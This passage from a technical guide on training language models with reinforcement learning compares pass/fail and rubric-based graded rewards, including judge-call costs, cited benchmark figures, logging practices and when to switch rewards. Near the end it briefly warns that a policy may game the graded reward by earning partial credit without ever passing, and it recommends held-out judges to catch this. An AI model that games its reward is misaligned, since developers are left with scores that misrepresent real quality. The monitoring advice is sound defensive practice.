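| All-fail, no pass in many samples | Easier prompts, hints, a short warm start, partial credit | Dependence on help, or a misleading score |
| All-pass | Skip solved prompts, add harder ones, grade only correct answers | Forgetting, extra judging |
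| Both, with enough mixed prompts | Dynamic sampling | Discarded answers |

### What the judging costs

A rubric shifts some of the work from generating answers to judging them. Scoring six answers to a prompt against 25 criteria takes 150 verdicts, while pass/fail judging takes six. If each verdict is a separate call, 1,000 prompts require 150,000 calls with the rubric and 6,000 with pass/fail judging.

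The cost of judging rises more slowly than the number of calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judging each criterion separately with judging the whole rubric in one call. For one judge, Luna, the separate calls cost $1.84, or 1.82 times the $1.01 for the combined calls. The difference is this small because a judge writes about every criterion either way, and because providers discount the text that repeated calls share. Without that discount, the ratio would have been 2.36.

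*RubricEM* (2026) estimates a larger saving, of 60% to 70%, from scoring an entire rollout in one call. Its rollouts are long, so sending each one to the judge repeatedly is expensive. But the estimate comes from comparing two systems that use different judges at different prices, so the single call may not account for the whole saving.

Comparing answers in pairs takes much more compute. *MatrixReward* (2026) tests several ways of judging groups of eight answers, each of which contains 28 pairs. The table gives the average score over four benchmarks after training.

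| Method | Judge calls per group | Judge tokens (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone (SAW) | 8 | 0.07 | 57.42 |
| Pairs (RRC-SCR) | 28 | 0.58 | 61.79 |
| Pairs, all criteria in one call (MatrixReward) | 28 | 0.52 | 62.23 |
| Pairs, one criterion per call (MatrixReward) | 112 | 2.00 | 63.02 |

Most of the improvement came with the move from single answers to pairs. Splitting the criteria across separate calls added 0.8 points but used almost four times as many tokens. The methods differ in more than the number of calls, but on these figures a developer should try a single call for the whole rubric first.

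The two methods should be compared by how much compute each needs to produce one group with contrast. In the invented test, dynamic sampling with the pass/fail reward needs five prompts per useful group, which means 30 answers and 30 verdicts. Partial credit needs about 1.5 prompts, or nine answers and 224 separate verdicts. That is 21 fewer answers but 194 more verdicts, so partial credit uses less compute only if generating an answer takes more compute than about nine verdicts. This is probably true for an agent that works for minutes on each attempt, but probably not for a model that writes one paragraph. If one call can cover the whole rubric, partial credit needs only nine calls, although each is longer.

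This calculation gives every useful group the same weight, but the policy may learn more from a group that contrasts a full pass with a failure than from one that contrasts two failures.

### What to monitor, and when to switch

During training, a developer should log the shares of all-fail, all-pass and mixed groups separately, because the contrast rate can fall when the policy improves. In the *DAPO* run, the share of prompts that the policy solved every time kept rising, which calls for harder prompts rather than a new reward. In one of Nie and colleagues' Sign runs, the all-fail share fell from 70% to 10%, while in the matching GRPO run about 70% of groups still had no contrast after 200 steps.

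A run with a graded reward should also log the pass/fail verdict, even if the policy never trains on it. Otherwise, a developer can't tell whether a rising score means that more answers pass or that failing answers score higher. Response length, entropy and the pass rate on each criterion help explain changes in the score. The run also needs held-out checks by a judge that took no part in training, for the reasons given in the discussion of gaming.

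Switching from a pass/fail reward to a graded one makes sense when every answer fails in most groups, extra sampling yields few or no passes, and simpler remedies have not helped. The graded score must also rank failed answers sensibly, which experts can check by comparing pairs of them without seeing their scores. If the experts agree with the rubric only about half the time, its ranking is no better than chance, and partial credit would create reward differences that carry no information about quality.

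Switching back to the pass/fail reward makes most sense once enough groups contain both passes and failures, provided that a near miss has little value to the user. A graded score that climbs for a long time while the number of full passes levels off is also a warning that the policy may be earning partial credit with a method that can't lead to a pass. Further training would make that method harder to unlearn. If users benefit from partly complete answers, full passes are the wrong measure, and the graded reward can stay.

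If a developer can't tell from the logs which reward to use, they can start two short runs from the same checkpoint, one with each reward. Both runs should use the same prompts and the same total budget for generation, judging and updates. Training scores under different rewards are not comparable, so the developer should choose by grading both runs' answers to held-out prompts in the same way.
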